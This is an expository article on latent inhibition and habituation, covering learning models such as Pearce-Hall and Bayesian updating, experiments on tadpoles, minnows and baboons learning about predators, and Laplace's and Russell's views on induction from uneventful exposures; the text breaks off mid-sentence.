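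Control over the stimulus may also matter. Weiss and Friedman gave rats 30 presentations of white noise in a two-sided box. Some rats could end the noise by crossing to the other side, and each had a partner that heard the same pattern of noise but could not stop it. When the noise later became a warning signal, the rats with control learned to avoid the danger as fast as rats that had never heard the noise, but the rats without control learned more slowly. Weiss and Brown take this as support for their hypothesis that an animal learns during exposure that the stimulus is unrelated to other events or to its own behaviour, and has to unlearn this first.

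### Attention and associability

Several theories attribute latent inhibition to a loss of attention. Lubow argued that animals learn to ignore a stimulus when nothing follows it. Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to whatever best predicts an outcome and neglect the rest. Pearce and Hall proposed nearly the opposite in 1980, that animals attend to a stimulus while its consequences are uncertain and lose attention to it once they can predict them. A tone that never leads to anything is perfectly predictable, so attention to it falls.

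Pearce and Hall worked with Kaye on a revision of the theory. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a computer program that simulates models of conditioning, give the reason: in the original version, the associability of a harmless stimulus dropped to zero after a single trial. The revised rule averages over experience instead:

α_n = γ|λ − V| + (1 − γ)α_(n−1)

Here *α* is associability, *λ* is the size of the outcome (1 for a shock, 0 for nothing), and *V* is how strongly the animal expected that outcome. The difference |*λ* − *V*| is the animal's surprise, and *γ* is the weight given to the most recent trial. When a shock comes, the animal's expectation of shock rises by *k* × *α*, where *α* is the associability left over from earlier trials. The constant *k* depends on how noticeable the tone and the shock are.

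Suppose *γ* is 0.3 and a new tone starts with an associability of 1. During an uneventful exposure, *λ* and *V* are both 0, so there is no surprise and associability falls to 70% of its previous value. It is 0.7 after one exposure, 0.17 after five and 0.03 after ten. If *k* is 0.2, the first shock after ten exposures raises the expectation of shock by only 0.006, compared with 0.2 in a rat that has never heard the tone. But that shock is a complete surprise, so it raises associability to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.32, and the pre-exposed rat learns more than ten times as much from the second shock as from the first. The table shows the expectation of shock in each rat as the shocks continue.

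| Shocks so far | New tone | Tone after ten uneventful exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The experienced rat learns about three shocks later than the newcomer. The importance of this delay depends on how much harm each shock does. Three extra mild shocks or bouts of nausea may do little lasting damage. Suppose instead that each attack kills one animal in five, and that an animal avoids the signal once its expectation of attack passes 0.5. A newcomer needs three attacks to learn this, and 51% of newcomers survive three (0.8³). An animal with ten safe exposures needs six, and only 26% survive six. If the first strike always kills, slower learning makes no difference, because only the wariness the animal already had can save it. Latent inhibition is therefore most harmful when the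 first strikes do serious damage but leave some animals alive to learn.

The rule does not fit all the evidence on the number of exposures. With *γ* at 0.3, associability is close to zero after about ten exposures, and the first shock always restores it to about 0.3, so further exposures add almost nothing. Yet 1,300 exposures slowed rabbits' learning more than 100 did. A smaller *γ* spreads the decline over more exposures. At 0.05, associability is 0.36 after 20 exposures and 0.13 after 40, but the first shock then raises it only to 0.17. The same *γ* sets the speed of both changes, so in this model an animal that slowly loses its readiness to learn also regains it slowly. The rule also does not easily explain why three early pairings protected some animals, since 480 uneventful presentations should bring associability close to zero whatever came before them.

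An experiment by Domjan counts against the idea that latent inhibition is simply a loss of attention. He gave rats repeated choices between water and a saccharin solution, and they went on preferring saccharin, which suggests that they still noticed it. When illness later followed the saccharin, they learned a weaker aversion than rats that had never tasted it.

### Interference in memory

Other theories hold that the animal does learn to link the familiar tone with the shock but fails to show it. Bouton argues that the surroundings help determine whether the animal retrieves its memory of the tone with shock or its older memory of the tone alone. Miller and his colleagues argue that the animal also links the tone with the place where the tone was first played, and that this link interferes with its response to the tone.

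These theories predict that the hidden fear could emerge without further pairings. Kasprow and colleagues tested this by reminding animals of the shock, without the tone, in a different place, which reduced latent inhibition. Grahame and colleagues reduced it by extinguishing the animals' association with the place of exposure. Neither treatment paired the tone and shock again, so the animals had apparently learned more from the original pairings than their behaviour had shown. The evidence about place is mixed, however, and Hall and Minor, among others, found conflicting results.

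Wagner's theory, which explains lasting habituation by an association between place and stimulus, extends to latent inhibition. In a place where the animal already expects the tone, the tone is less available for learning as well as for producing a response. Moving the animal to a new place should therefore restore normal learning, and so should time spent in the old place without the tone, provided that it comes before the pairings. Bouton's theory also predicts an effect of place, but the two theories differ on when the loss occurs. On Wagner's account, the animal learns less during the pairings themselves, so a reminder afterwards should recover little. This makes the reminder results hard for Wagner's theory to explain.

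Hall and Rodríguez explain latent inhibition through both attention and a learned expectation that nothing will follow the stimulus. They assume that a new stimulus makes an animal expect some event, but no particular one. Each uneventful exposure strengthens an opposing association between the stimulus and "no event", until the two cancel out. The stimulus then accurately predicts that nothing will follow, so its associability falls, as Pearce and Hall proposed. Hall and Rodríguez's account helps explain why exposure slows later learning whatever the outcome. A safety signal for shock, by contrast, has no effect on a signal for food. If they are right, harmless experience with a smell would slow an animal's learning about any danger the smell later signalled, including dangers the animal had never met.

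### Learning rates and uncertainty

An animal might also learn slowly because it counts all of its experience. *Human latent inhibition* uses an example with 80 exposures to the stimulus before conditioning. If 20 pairings follow, the outcome has come after the stimulus on 20 of 100 occasions, so the overall relation between them is 0.2. Someone who had seen only the pairings would put it at 1. On this view, the animal with more experience reacts less because it has more evidence, most of which points to safety.

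Dayan, Kakade and Montague developed a related idea in 2000. They treated conditioning as Bayesian inference, in which a learner revises its beliefs according to the evidence. The learner estimates how strongly the tone predicts the outcome, with some uncertainty. That uncertainty sets the learning rate, because new evidence should change an uncertain estimate more than a certain one. Uneventful exposures reduce the uncertainty, so the learning rate falls.

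In the standard formula, the learning rate is *u*/(*u* + *r*), where *u* is the variance of the learner's estimate and *r* is the variance of individual outcomes. If *r* is 1 and *u* starts at 1, the rate for a new tone is 1/2. After *n* exposures, *u* has fallen to 1/(1 + *n*) and the rate is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.08 after ten.

So far this resembles the Pearce and Hall rule, but the two differ after the first shock. In the simplest Bayesian model, uncertainty depends only on how many observations the learner has made, so the shock counts as an eleventh observation like any other, and the learning rate falls again, to 1/13. With these numbers, a learner with ten safe exposures needs eleven shocks to expect shock as strongly as a newcomer does after one.

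Slow learning after safe exposure is the correct response if the relation between tone and shock never changes. Real hazards do change, for example when a predator moves into an area that had none. A Bayesian learner that allows for change stays somewhat uncertain however long the quiet lasts, and it can treat a surprising shock as a sign that its old evidence is out of date. Pearce and Hall's rule can approximate this, because a surprise restores most of the animal's readiness to learn. Whether slow learning is an error therefore depends partly on how often such changes happen where the animal lives.

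### Whether habituation and latent inhibition change together

The same exposures can produce both habituation and latent inhibition. Jordan, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *Habituation, latent inhibition, and extinction*, measured both effects in the same rats. In their first experiment, thirsty rats heard 20-second bursts of white noise while they drank. The rats scored 0.07 at the first burst, on a drinking score where 0.5 means no reaction. After 20 bursts over two days, they scored 0.48, while rats hearing the noise for the first time scored 0.12. Each rat then received one pairing of noise and shock a day. The experienced rats reacted less to the noise on the second day, but by the fourth day the groups no longer differed. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference on the second day may have come from the newcomers' unlearned alarm at the noise.

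Their second experiment avoided this problem. Rats pressed a lever for food, and the noise hardly interrupted them even the first time, so there was no measurable habituation. Rats that had already heard the noise 30 times were still slower to learn that it signalled shock. The difference was again clear only on the second day of conditioning, which suggests that experimenters can easily miss latent inhibition if they test too early or too late.

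Other evidence separates habituation from latent inhibition. Domjan and Siegel found that after rabbits had stopped blinking at a stimulus, further exposures to it continued to slow their eyelid conditioning. Weiss, Friedman and McGregor found that rats with damage to the septum, a region deep in the forebrain, still habituated to a stimulus that interrupted their drinking but no longer showed latent inhibition. Weiss and Brown described that experiment before it was published, so it deserves less weight. One or two presentations can produce lasting habituation, but nobody appears to have reported latent inhibition after so few.

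An experiment at Duke University also separated habituation from latent inhibition. Experimenters exposed rats to a noise, some in chambers with ventilation fans running (72 decibels of background sound) and others in quieter chambers (58 decibels). The rats' activity in response to the noise fell at about the same rate in both. Later, when the noise signalled sugar water, the earlier exposure slowed learning in the loud chambers but sped it up in the quiet ones, as measured by how long the rats spent at the food cup. Similar habituation therefore went with opposite effects on learning, which suggests that calm behaviour is a poor guide to how fast an animal will learn about danger.

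Jordan and colleagues also found an effect that none of the main theories predicts. After both groups had fully learned to fear the noise, the experimenters stopped the shocks. The rats with safe exposure stayed afraid for longer in both experiments. In the second, they were still suppressing their lever-pressing almost completely after 14 days without shock, while the rats without safe exposure had largely recovered. Attention theories don't explain a difference at this stage. Interference theories suggest faster extinction, because the memory that nothing follows the noise should return. Rosenberg and colleagues did find less fear of a familiar stimulus during extinction, in four experiments that used both a familiar and a new stimulus with each rat. If Jordan and colleagues' result holds under some conditions, safe exposure may delay fear and then make it more persistent.

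### Whether a familiar stimulus signals safety

A familiar stimulus could make an animal slower to learn fear because the animal has stopped attending to it or because it has come to see the stimulus as a sign of safety. Rescorla tested this by giving rats a shock after a light alone but not after the light and a tone together, so that the tone signaled safety. Rats new to the tone learned to be less afraid when they heard it. Rats that had already heard the tone many times without consequence did not learn to treat the combination differently from the light alone. If uneventful exposure had made the tone a safety signal, these rats should have learned the difference more easily.

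This supports a loss of associability, since the exposed rats were slow to learn that the tone signalled something good as well as something bad. The exception found with rats, exposure alongside something new each time, seems to extend to people. In *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure with several novel stimuli* (Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), students defended space stations in a video game, where a coloured light came to signal an attacking ship. Some students had first seen this light seven times with no attack, either alone or with a different new light each time. Seeing it with new lights slowed learning more than seeing it alone. In a second experiment, a light first seen with new lights also reduced people's response to another signal of attack.

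The two kinds of exposure may differ only in degree. Liberal and colleagues compared rats exposed to a flavour alongside new flavours with rats exposed to it alone, and found no reliable difference in how much the first flavour weakened avoidance of another. They could not rule out that ordinary exposure makes a stimulus a weak safety signal, an effect that larger groups might reveal.

### Problems with control groups

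Control animals usually spend the exposure phase in the chamber without the stimulus, such as a tone, which gives them uneventful exposure to the chamber. When shocks begin, they may therefore learn less about the chamber and more about the tone. Sokoloff, Lindquist and Steinmetz, in *The Effect of Context and CS Preexposure on Acquisition*, describe an earlier rabbit experiment in which this happened. The apparent latent inhibition came from faster learning in the rabbits that had been exposed only to the chamber, not from slower learning in the rabbits that had heard the tone.

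This does not explain away latent inhibition in general, because each of Lubow and Moore's animals learned about a familiar and a new stimulus in the same surroundings. But it means that a difference between two groups may overstate how much exposure slowed learning. An experimenter who wants to measure that slowing needs a third group with no experience of either the chamber or the stimulus.

### Latent inhibition in people

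The evidence in people is weaker than the number of positive results suggests. The review *Human latent inhibition* covers 59 studies of adults, 52 of which found some slowing after exposure. But the reviewers concluded that none of the studies had the controls needed to attribute the slowing to exposure alone.

Latent inhibition is hard to study in people because they usually need instructions and something to do. In one common task, participants count how often a particular group of three letters appears on a screen, with a shape in the background. Later, the shape predicts when a score counter will go up, and participants who saw it earlier take longer to learn this. But the shape was of no use in the counting task, so they may have learned to disregard it because of that task, which would not happen to a rat that merely heard a tone. The studies used 11 different procedures, and the same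 explanation may not apply to all of them.

Latent inhibition has also failed to appear in simpler procedures. Myers and Schnirman (2022) studied eyeblink conditioning in rabbits and people. They compared exposure to a stimulus alone with exposure to the stimulus and the unconditioned stimulus at unrelated times. The second treatment produces learned irrelevance. In both species, the number of exposures that produced learned irrelevance did not produce latent inhibition. Under some conditions, people who have had only uneventful experience with a signal may therefore learn about it as quickly as people who have never encountered it, though earlier eyelid experiments found that such experience slowed learning.

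### When exposure speeds learning

In some experiments, a familiar stimulus is easier to learn about. The laboratory that varied the fan noise had earlier exposed rats to either a tone or a light 80 times, with nothing following it. When both the tone and the light began to signal sugar water, these rats spent more time at the food cup during the familiar signal than rats that had not encountered that signal before. They also moved around less in response to the familiar signal, which many researchers would have counted as latent inhibition. The low activity was probably due to habituation, since it was present from the start of training.

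Habituation might also explain the faster learning at the food cup. A new light makes a rat look around, which competes with going to the cup, and exposure removes that competition. Habituation cannot be the whole explanation, because the rats in the loud and quiet chambers had habituated equally but still learned at different speeds. Exposure might also give the animal a more detailed picture of the stimulus, making it easier to connect with something else. Bonardi, Brilot and Jennings found that after uneventful exposure to a sound, rats learned more slowly that it signalled an outcome but timed their responses to the outcome better.

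The experiments at the food cup concerned reward, so they do not show that an animal would learn faster about a danger. In 2025, Haselgrove and colleagues reported faster learning in people, using neutral events on a screen. Participants saw one stimulus 20 times, among distractors that were either new each time or repeated. They then learned that this stimulus, and a new one, predicted a target. When the distractors kept changing, participants learned faster about the familiar stimulus. When the distractors were the same as before, they learned more slowly about it, as in ordinary latent inhibition.

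Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy proposed that learning is slow when a stimulus and its surroundings are equally familiar or equally new, and faster when they differ. A familiar stimulus stands out among unfamiliar ones. If they are right, a change in the surroundings could not only undo the effect of safe exposure but turn the exposure into an advantage for later learning, although nobody has yet shown this for a real hazard.

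### What a simulation of the rival models reproduced

Fixman and colleagues used PALMS to compare several models on the same experimental designs. In one design, the first group received a stimulus and an outcome with no consistent relation between them, the second received only the stimulus, and the third received neither. In real experiments, when the stimulus later predicts the outcome, the first group learns this most slowly and the third learns it fastest.

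The revised Pearce and Hall model reproduced the slowing after uneventful exposure. But it wrongly predicted that animals given the unrelated outcomes would learn faster than those given uneventful exposure, because the unpredictable outcomes kept surprise, and so associability, high. A modern version of Mackintosh's model reproduced the slowing after unrelated outcomes but not latent inhibition. In its equations, attention changes only when the outcome is larger or smaller than the animal expected, and during uneventful exposure the animal expects no outcome and gets none.

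Two combined models got the order of all three groups right. Le Pelley's hybrid model multiplies a Mackintosh associability by a Pearce and Hall one, and the other model is the researchers' own extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory in which learning depends on prediction error. In that extension, associability falls with every exposure, but falls more slowly when the animal does not fully expect the outcome. The agreement is encouraging, but the two models explain the order differently. In Le Pelley's model, the group with unrelated outcomes starts later training with much lower associability. In the extended Rescorla-Wagner model, the two exposed groups start at similar levels and diverge afterwards. The simulations therefore do not establish what exposure changes in the animal.

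Fixman and colleagues also simulated Haselgrove's experiment with two of the models, and neither reproduced it. The Pearce and Hall model predicted ordinary latent inhibition whether or not the distractors changed. Le Pelley's hybrid did the same within its normal range of settings. When the researchers set one associability to 0.05, far below the model's minimum of 0.5, it predicted faster learning about the familiar stimulus, but for both groups. Neither model could explain why the surroundings determine whether familiarity speeds or slows learning. The worked example with ten exposures is therefore a reasonable account of the simplest case, in which one stimulus becomes dangerous in the place where it was always harmless, but it is unreliable when the surroundings also change.

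## What safe exposure costs animals when the danger is real

In laboratory experiments on latent inhibition, the experimenter controls how severe the harm is, and the animals survive it. A predator can kill on its first attack, so an animal that is slow to recognise one may die before it can learn. Some of the clearest evidence comes from pond animals, which biologists can teach about danger with smells instead of shocks.

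### Wood frogs that smelled a salamander before hatching

Tiger salamanders eat wood frog tadpoles, but the tadpoles do not recognise them by instinct. The tadpoles usually learn the danger from alarm cues, chemicals that escape from an injured animal and warn others of its species. A tadpole that smells alarm cues together with an unfamiliar odour afterwards treats that odour as dangerous.

In *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment*, Thapa, Crane and colleagues (2024) taught tadpoles to fear salamander odour. They kept the tadpoles in pails in groups of 20 and added crushed tadpole and salamander odour to the water for an hour. The next day they put each tadpole in a cup and counted how often it swam across the middle in the four minutes before and the four minutes after they added salamander odour, since frightened tadpoles swim less. One hour of training was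 enough to make them swim less when they smelled salamander, while tadpoles trained with crushed tadpole and plain water did not react to the odour.

Maud Ferrari and Douglas Chivers tested whether harmless exposure to a predator's odour could stop tadpoles from later learning that it signals danger. In *Latent inhibition of predator recognition by embryonic amphibians* (2009), they exposed newly laid wood frog eggs to tiger salamander odour every day for five days, and other eggs to plain water. Two weeks after hatching, both groups smelled the salamander together with cues from injured tadpoles. When the researchers later tested them with salamander odour, the water group showed significant antipredator responses, but the tadpoles that had smelled the salamander in the egg showed no sign of having learned anything.

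A few days of uneventful exposure therefore kept the animals from learning about a real predator at least two weeks later. The same thing could plausibly happen in a pond if a salamander passes a fresh clutch of eggs and leaves its odour before there are any tadpoles for it to injure.

Ferrari and Chivers conclude that the embryos had learned to recognise the salamander as a non-predator. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the tadpoles would also have been slow to learn that the odour signalled danger if it had only become harder to associate with any outcome. A summation test could distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether exposure prevented the tadpoles from learning or only delayed them. In damselfish, repeated training overcame latent inhibition.

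Embryos can also learn about danger. Live Science's *In Egg, Frog Knows Predators Already* describes an experiment in which Alicia Mathis and colleagues exposed wood frog eggs to newt odour for three hours a day on six days, either mixed with crushed tadpole or alone. Two weeks after hatching, only the tadpoles exposed to the mixture recognised newts as a threat. Ferrari and Chivers (2009), in *Sophisticated early life lessons*, found that stronger alarm cues at the egg stage produced stronger responses to salamanders later. Depending on what accompanies it, the same odour can leave a tadpole more wary of a predator or less able to learn that the predator is dangerous.

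Not all amphibians learn as embryos. *When can embryos learn?* found no evidence of learning in spotted salamanders exposed to a predator's chemicals early or late in embryonic development. The exposed salamanders also survived encounters with the predator no better than unexposed ones. Few experiments in this field measure survival, and most measure only changes in behaviour.

### Safety that spreads to a related species

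An animal that wrongly learns that one predator is safe is at greater risk if it treats other predators as safe too. In *Learning about non-predators and safe places* (2011), Ferrari and Chivers exposed wood frog embryos to tiger salamander odour without any sign of risk. They then tried to teach the tadpoles to fear the salamander, a red-bellied newt or a goldfish. The tadpoles learned to fear the goldfish normally, but not the salamander or the newt, even though they had never met the newt.

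Prey that have learned to fear one predator usually respond to its close relatives too, but more weakly, whereas the tadpoles' learned safety appeared to apply as fully to the newt as to the salamander.

This is worrying because a tadpole that wrongly ignores a salamander may die, while one that wrongly fears a harmless newt only loses some feeding time. One would therefore expect fear to spread more widely than safety. However, the experiment may exaggerate the contrast. Neither group of exposed tadpoles showed any learning, so a weaker effect for the newt could not have been detected. With more training, the tadpoles might have learned about the newt sooner than about the salamander.

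Other species generalise learned safety less widely. Brown and colleagues taught young rainbow trout that the odour of pumpkinseed, a kind of sunfish, was harmless. The trout then failed to learn that pumpkinseed or the closely related longear sunfish was dangerous, but they did learn to fear rock bass, a more distant member of the sunfish family, and yellow perch, which belongs to another family.

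Visual exposure gives a similar result, as long as the water is clear. In *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators*, Chivers, Al-Batati and colleagues (2012) tested fathead minnows from a pond that had none of the predators in the study. Some minnows saw a brook trout in the next tank for an hour, twice a day for three days, while the others saw an empty tank. The exposure was safe only because the experimenters had arranged the tanks so that the trout could not strike at the minnows.

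The researchers then trained each minnow for one minute by releasing alarm cues into its tank while it could see a brook trout, a rainbow trout or a yellow perch. A day later they showed it one of the three fish and measured how long it swam and how long it hid. They used 360 minnows, 20 for each combination of exposure, training and test.

Minnows that had seen only an empty tank learned to fear both trout, but not the perch, after training with either trout. Minnows familiar with brook trout feared none of the fish after brook trout training, and they reacted only weakly to rainbow trout after rainbow trout training. Learned safety had spread partway from brook trout to rainbow trout, but it did not affect learning about the perch, which looks quite different.

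The researchers then repeated the experiment with new minnows and added clay to the other fish's tank, which cut visibility to about 20 centimetres. Minnows that had seen only an empty tank now feared all three fish after training with either trout. Minnows familiar with brook trout feared none of them, even after training with the rainbow trout.

Chivers and colleagues conclude that murky water impairs minnows' learning to recognise predators and non-predators. But they added clay only for the final test, after the minnows had done all their learning in clear water. The murk may have made the fish hard to tell apart during the test, and the minnows' weak fear of rainbow trout may have become too weak to detect. Even so, a minnow's caution depends on telling a dangerous fish from a familiar one, and poor visibility makes this harder.

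### Why prey need some protection from false alarms

Because prey learn new fears so quickly, it can be useful for safe exposure to block some of them. In many species, a single pairing of a new odour or sight with alarm cues is enough to teach fear. This speed is useful when the new thing is a predator, but other animals are usually nearby when a predator attacks, and prey can learn to fear the harmless ones too.

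According to *Coral Reef Fish Rapidly Learn to Identify Multiple Unknown Predators upon Recruitment*, young fish trained with several odours at once had no way to tell which were more dangerous and assigned the same level of risk to all of them. They could then respond too strongly to a predator that poses little risk and too weakly to a very dangerous one.

Suppose each harmless species in a pond has a one-in-five chance of being nearby during any attack, and a prey animal always learns to fear a species after one such pairing. After ten attacks, the chance that a given harmless species has never been nearby during one is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The prey would then fear nearly nine in ten of its harmless neighbours, and would hide from them when it could be feeding.

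Latent inhibition reduces this problem. An animal that has met a neighbour many times without harm will not learn to fear it from one coincidence, so it can learn to fear mostly what is unfamiliar. Ferrari and Chivers suggest that this may be why alarm cues have remained a reliable way to learn about predators. Other aquatic animals show the same effect. Crayfish exposed to goldfish odour for two hours over three consecutive days did not learn that it was dangerous, and minnows exposed to brook trout odour once a day for six days did not learn about the trout from a single lesson.

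The protection works well if predators rarely come near without attacking. But if a predator has lived in the pond for weeks without attacking, and a harmless unfamiliar animal arrives on the day of the predator's first attack, the prey will learn to fear the newcomer faster than it learns to fear the predator. Chivers and colleagues expect learned safety to be rarer than learned fear because its mistakes are more harmful. They also note that some prey meet far more harmless species than dangerous ones, and so have more opportunities to learn safety.

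### Wild animals that live near people

Many wild animals now have frequent harmless encounters with people, and their defences weaken. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* (Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues, 2020) combined 1,049 average measurements of antipredator traits, such as flight and vigilance, from animals in cities, in captivity and under domestication. The traits weakened from the first generation of contact, and fastest at the beginning. They reached their lowest level after about 30 generations of domestication and about 90 generations of city life. The trend in captivity was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

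Habituation is only one possible cause of the decline. Bold animals may be more likely to move into cities, their offspring may do better there, and growing up near people may change how an animal develops. Geffroy and colleagues infer from the rapid early decline that learning or development explains at least part of it, since evolution alone would probably be slower. Most of the urban data came from birds, so the 90-generation figure may not hold for mammals or reptiles.

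Animals relax more around some people than others. *Are Human Super-Predators Always Super-Scary?* (Dsouza, Shanker and Thaker, 2025) combined 44 studies of 38 species to compare animals exposed to some kind of human activity with unexposed animals. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, so that results from different species can be compared. A negative number means animals showed less of the behaviour where people were active.

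| Human activity | Feeding | Vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and fishing | −1.19 | +1.10 |
| Tourism, hiking and similar visits | +0.33 (not significant) | +0.83 |
| Roads and settlements | −0.26 (not significant) | −1.34 |

Animals that people hunted fed much less and watched much more. Those that met only visitors were still more vigilant than undisturbed animals, so harmless contact had not generally eliminated their caution. But some species, including blackbirds and whale sharks, did not change their feeding or vigilance around visitors, which Dsouza and colleagues interpret as habituation. The comparison cannot confirm this, because an animal that never feared visitors would give the same result as one that had learned to ignore them. Elk were the only species with data on both behaviours under both hunting and harmless contact. They were wary in both cases, possibly because people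 had hunted them for so long.

The meta-analysis leaves out flight distance, the measure researchers use most often to study tolerance of people. Lower vigilance near roads is also hard to interpret because it may be justified. Roads can remove the cover that ambush predators need, and people can scare predators away.

Neither meta-analysis counted deaths. Geffroy and colleagues state that weakened defences make animals particularly vulnerable to predators, but they infer this from the loss of the defences. They also mention that captive-reared animals often suffer heavy losses to predators after release. These animals may lack many other skills, so the deaths cannot all be attributed to habituation. Dsouza and colleagues say that their work does not connect changes in behaviour to changes in population.

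A study that directly measured how habituation affects survival would compare death rates in habituated and unhabituated animals facing the same hunters or predators. It would also have to account for the protection people provide, because a habituated group might lose fewer animals while researchers are present and more after they leave. Fear can also lead to deaths, as when roe deer and wild boar change where they live because of hunting and become more likely to die in collisions with vehicles.

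### Baboons after a leopard kill

If habituation to people lowered an animal's guard in general, a life-threatening event might raise it again, including towards people. Allan, Bailey and Hill had a rare chance to test this, described in *Consistency in the flight and visual orientation distances of habituated chacma baboons* (2021). They were following a group of more than 80 wild baboons in the Soutpansberg Mountains of South Africa when a leopard killed an adult male. Researchers had first habituated the group to people around 2005.

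Bailey began walking towards individual baboons 49 minutes after the first alarm calls, and approached 16 of them three times each over the next six hours. She recorded how close she was when the baboon looked at her and when it moved away. To compare these approaches after the kill with ordinary conditions, she also approached each baboon 12 times under ordinary conditions.

Under ordinary conditions, the baboons typically moved away when she was about 1.7 metres from them. In the hours after the kill, they moved away at an average of 1.72 metres on the first approach, 1.65 on the second and 1.27 on the third. They looked at her slightly sooner than usual on the first approach, but this faded. Baboons that were more tolerant under ordinary conditions were generally also more tolerant after the kill.

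A model combining all the approaches estimated that flight distance was about 15% longer after the kill, with a plausible range from 15% shorter to 54% longer. At these distances, even a 54% increase would add less than a metre. By contrast, neighbouring groups that had not been habituated fled from the researchers at more than 100 metres.

The baboons still gave alarm calls or attacked when they met leopards, pythons, eagles and unfamiliar baboons. They also fled from local farm workers, who sometimes chased them and threw stones, and were seen avoiding these workers from more than 200 metres away. This suggests that the baboons had learned that a particular kind of person was harmless but still feared other people and predators.

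The study covers one kill in one group, and the observations of leopards and farm workers were informal. The lack of change may also reflect two effects that cancelled out. A frightened baboon might be jumpier around people but also prefer to stay near them, because people deter leopards. Bailey also could not begin immediately after the attack, when fear was probably strongest.

The evidence that habituation to people carries over to predators is weaker. In one study, urban fox squirrels that let people come closer also reacted less to signs of predators. Allan and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the study's design, and that city squirrels may simply have had little experience of predators.

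Even when animals habituate only to particular people, other people can still endanger them. A poacher who looked and walked like a researcher could probably get within a few metres of these baboons, unless other cues revealed the difference. Fish can tell snorkellers from spearfishers, but species that are worse at distinguishing people may be easier to hunt after harmless contact.

### What limits the danger, and what does not

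Specificity gives the most reliable protection, because an animal that has learned to ignore one thing can still learn to fear another that seems different. But what seems different depends on the animal's senses, which may not separate dangerous things from harmless ones. Thapa and colleagues found that tadpoles trained to fear the odour of larval salamanders did not fear the odour of adults, and those trained on adults did not fear larvae, even though both eat tadpoles. If learned safety is equally specific, a tadpole familiar with larvae might still learn normally about adults. The newt experiment shows that learned safety can also carry over from one species to another.

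Time away from a harmless stimulus restores much of the wariness an animal lost through habituation, but only if the animal was wary to begin with. Wood frog tadpoles have no inborn fear of salamanders to recover. Safe exposure instead makes it harder for them to learn that salamanders are dangerous, and this latent inhibition lasted at least two weeks.

Alarm cues let an animal learn from another's injury. Latent inhibition means that a tadpole needs extra experience to learn that a familiar predator is dangerous, and it can get that experience by smelling injured neighbours, without being bitten itself. Familiar predators may become frightening again this way in the wild, since repeated training reversed latent inhibition in damselfish. But the neighbours must be close enough to detect, and there must be enough attacks to overcome the earlier safe experience, so alarm cues do little for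 the first victims or for animals living alone.

Animals do not seem to learn safety from each other as readily as they learn danger. *Can Convict Cichlids (Amatitlania siquia) Socially Learn the Degree of Predation Risk* reports that these freshwater fish can learn from their own experience that something is harmless, but not by watching others. A calm companion may have missed the threat, may not recognise it or may be too hungry to react, so its calmness is weak evidence of safety, and a fish that relied on it could copy a mistake.

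Differences in wariness between individuals may also protect a population, though not the animals that are too bold. Geffroy and colleagues found that domesticated populations still contained both wary and unwary animals after about 30 generations, when average defences had already reached their lowest level. That variation later declined. They recommend that conservationists expose captive-bred animals to predators or predator cues before release, so that the animals relearn their defences.

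## What a run of uneventful exposures shows about a rare hazard

Whether an animal is wrong to relax after harmless encounters depends on how much evidence of safety they provide. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) describes a chicken that comes to expect food whenever it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, until one day he wrings its neck instead. Each feeding gave the chicken another reason to expect the next, so it had the most reason to expect food on the day he killed it.

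Repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same, but Russell asks separately whether it gives them a good reason to. David Hume had argued that reasoning from experience assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that no reasoning can support this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls it the Uniformity Principle. Russell accepts a principle of this kind without proof, because all expectations about the future depend on it. In his chapter *On Induction*, he says that the more often two things have occurred together without a known exception, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time, though the probability can only approach certainty and never reach it.

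Russell adds that a probability depends on the evidence someone has. A person who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect all swans to be white, but should become less sure after learning that colour varies greatly within many species. The chicken lacked comparable knowledge of why farmers keep chickens.

Russell's principle shows which way a belief should change, but not by how much. For a hazard that rarely strikes, the change should often be tiny.

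### Laplace's estimate and the 95% upper bound

Suppose an animal has met something *n* times without harm. The observed rate of harm, zero, is a poor estimate of the risk because it is the same after one exposure as after a thousand. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better estimate, which starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then updates on the evidence. After *n* harmless exposures, the chance of harm on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1/2 before any exposure, 1/12 after ten and about 0.3% after 300.

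Laplace's starting assumption is very pessimistic, since it gives an unfamiliar pebble an even chance of hurting whoever first touches it. Someone with more background knowledge might start with an estimate of 1 in 1,000, held as firmly as if they had seen one strike in 1,000 exposures. After 300 quiet exposures, their estimate would be 1 in 1,300. The same run lowers Laplace's estimate from 50% to 0.3%, but theirs only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

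The upper bound is the highest strike rate at which the quiet run would still have a 5% chance of happening, and calculating it does not require a starting belief. If the strike rate is *h* and the exposures are independent, the chance of *n* quiet exposures in a row is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a strike rate of about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 exposures. A run of 300 quiet exposures is therefore fairly good evidence against a hazard that strikes once in 100 exposures. It is hardly any evidence against one that strikes once in 1,000, which would spare an animal for all 300 exposures 74% of the time. The bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that claim would need a starting belief.

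In the earlier example, where harm was 1,000 times as bad as a missed meal, an animal did best to avoid anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of hurting it. Laplace's estimate falls to that level after 998 quiet exposures, and the upper bound does so after about 3,000. A rat that smelled a cat once a day would need more than eight years to reach 3,000 exposures, far longer than rats live.

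### Frequent hazards and rare ones

Most unfamiliar things cannot hurt an animal at all, and Laplace's starting assumption gives no weight to a strike rate of exactly zero. A more realistic calculation allows for two kinds of thing. With probability *q* the thing is hazardous and has strike rate *h*, and otherwise it is harmless. A harmless thing always produces a quiet run, while a hazardous one does so with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. After *n* quiet exposures, the probability that the thing is hazardous is therefore

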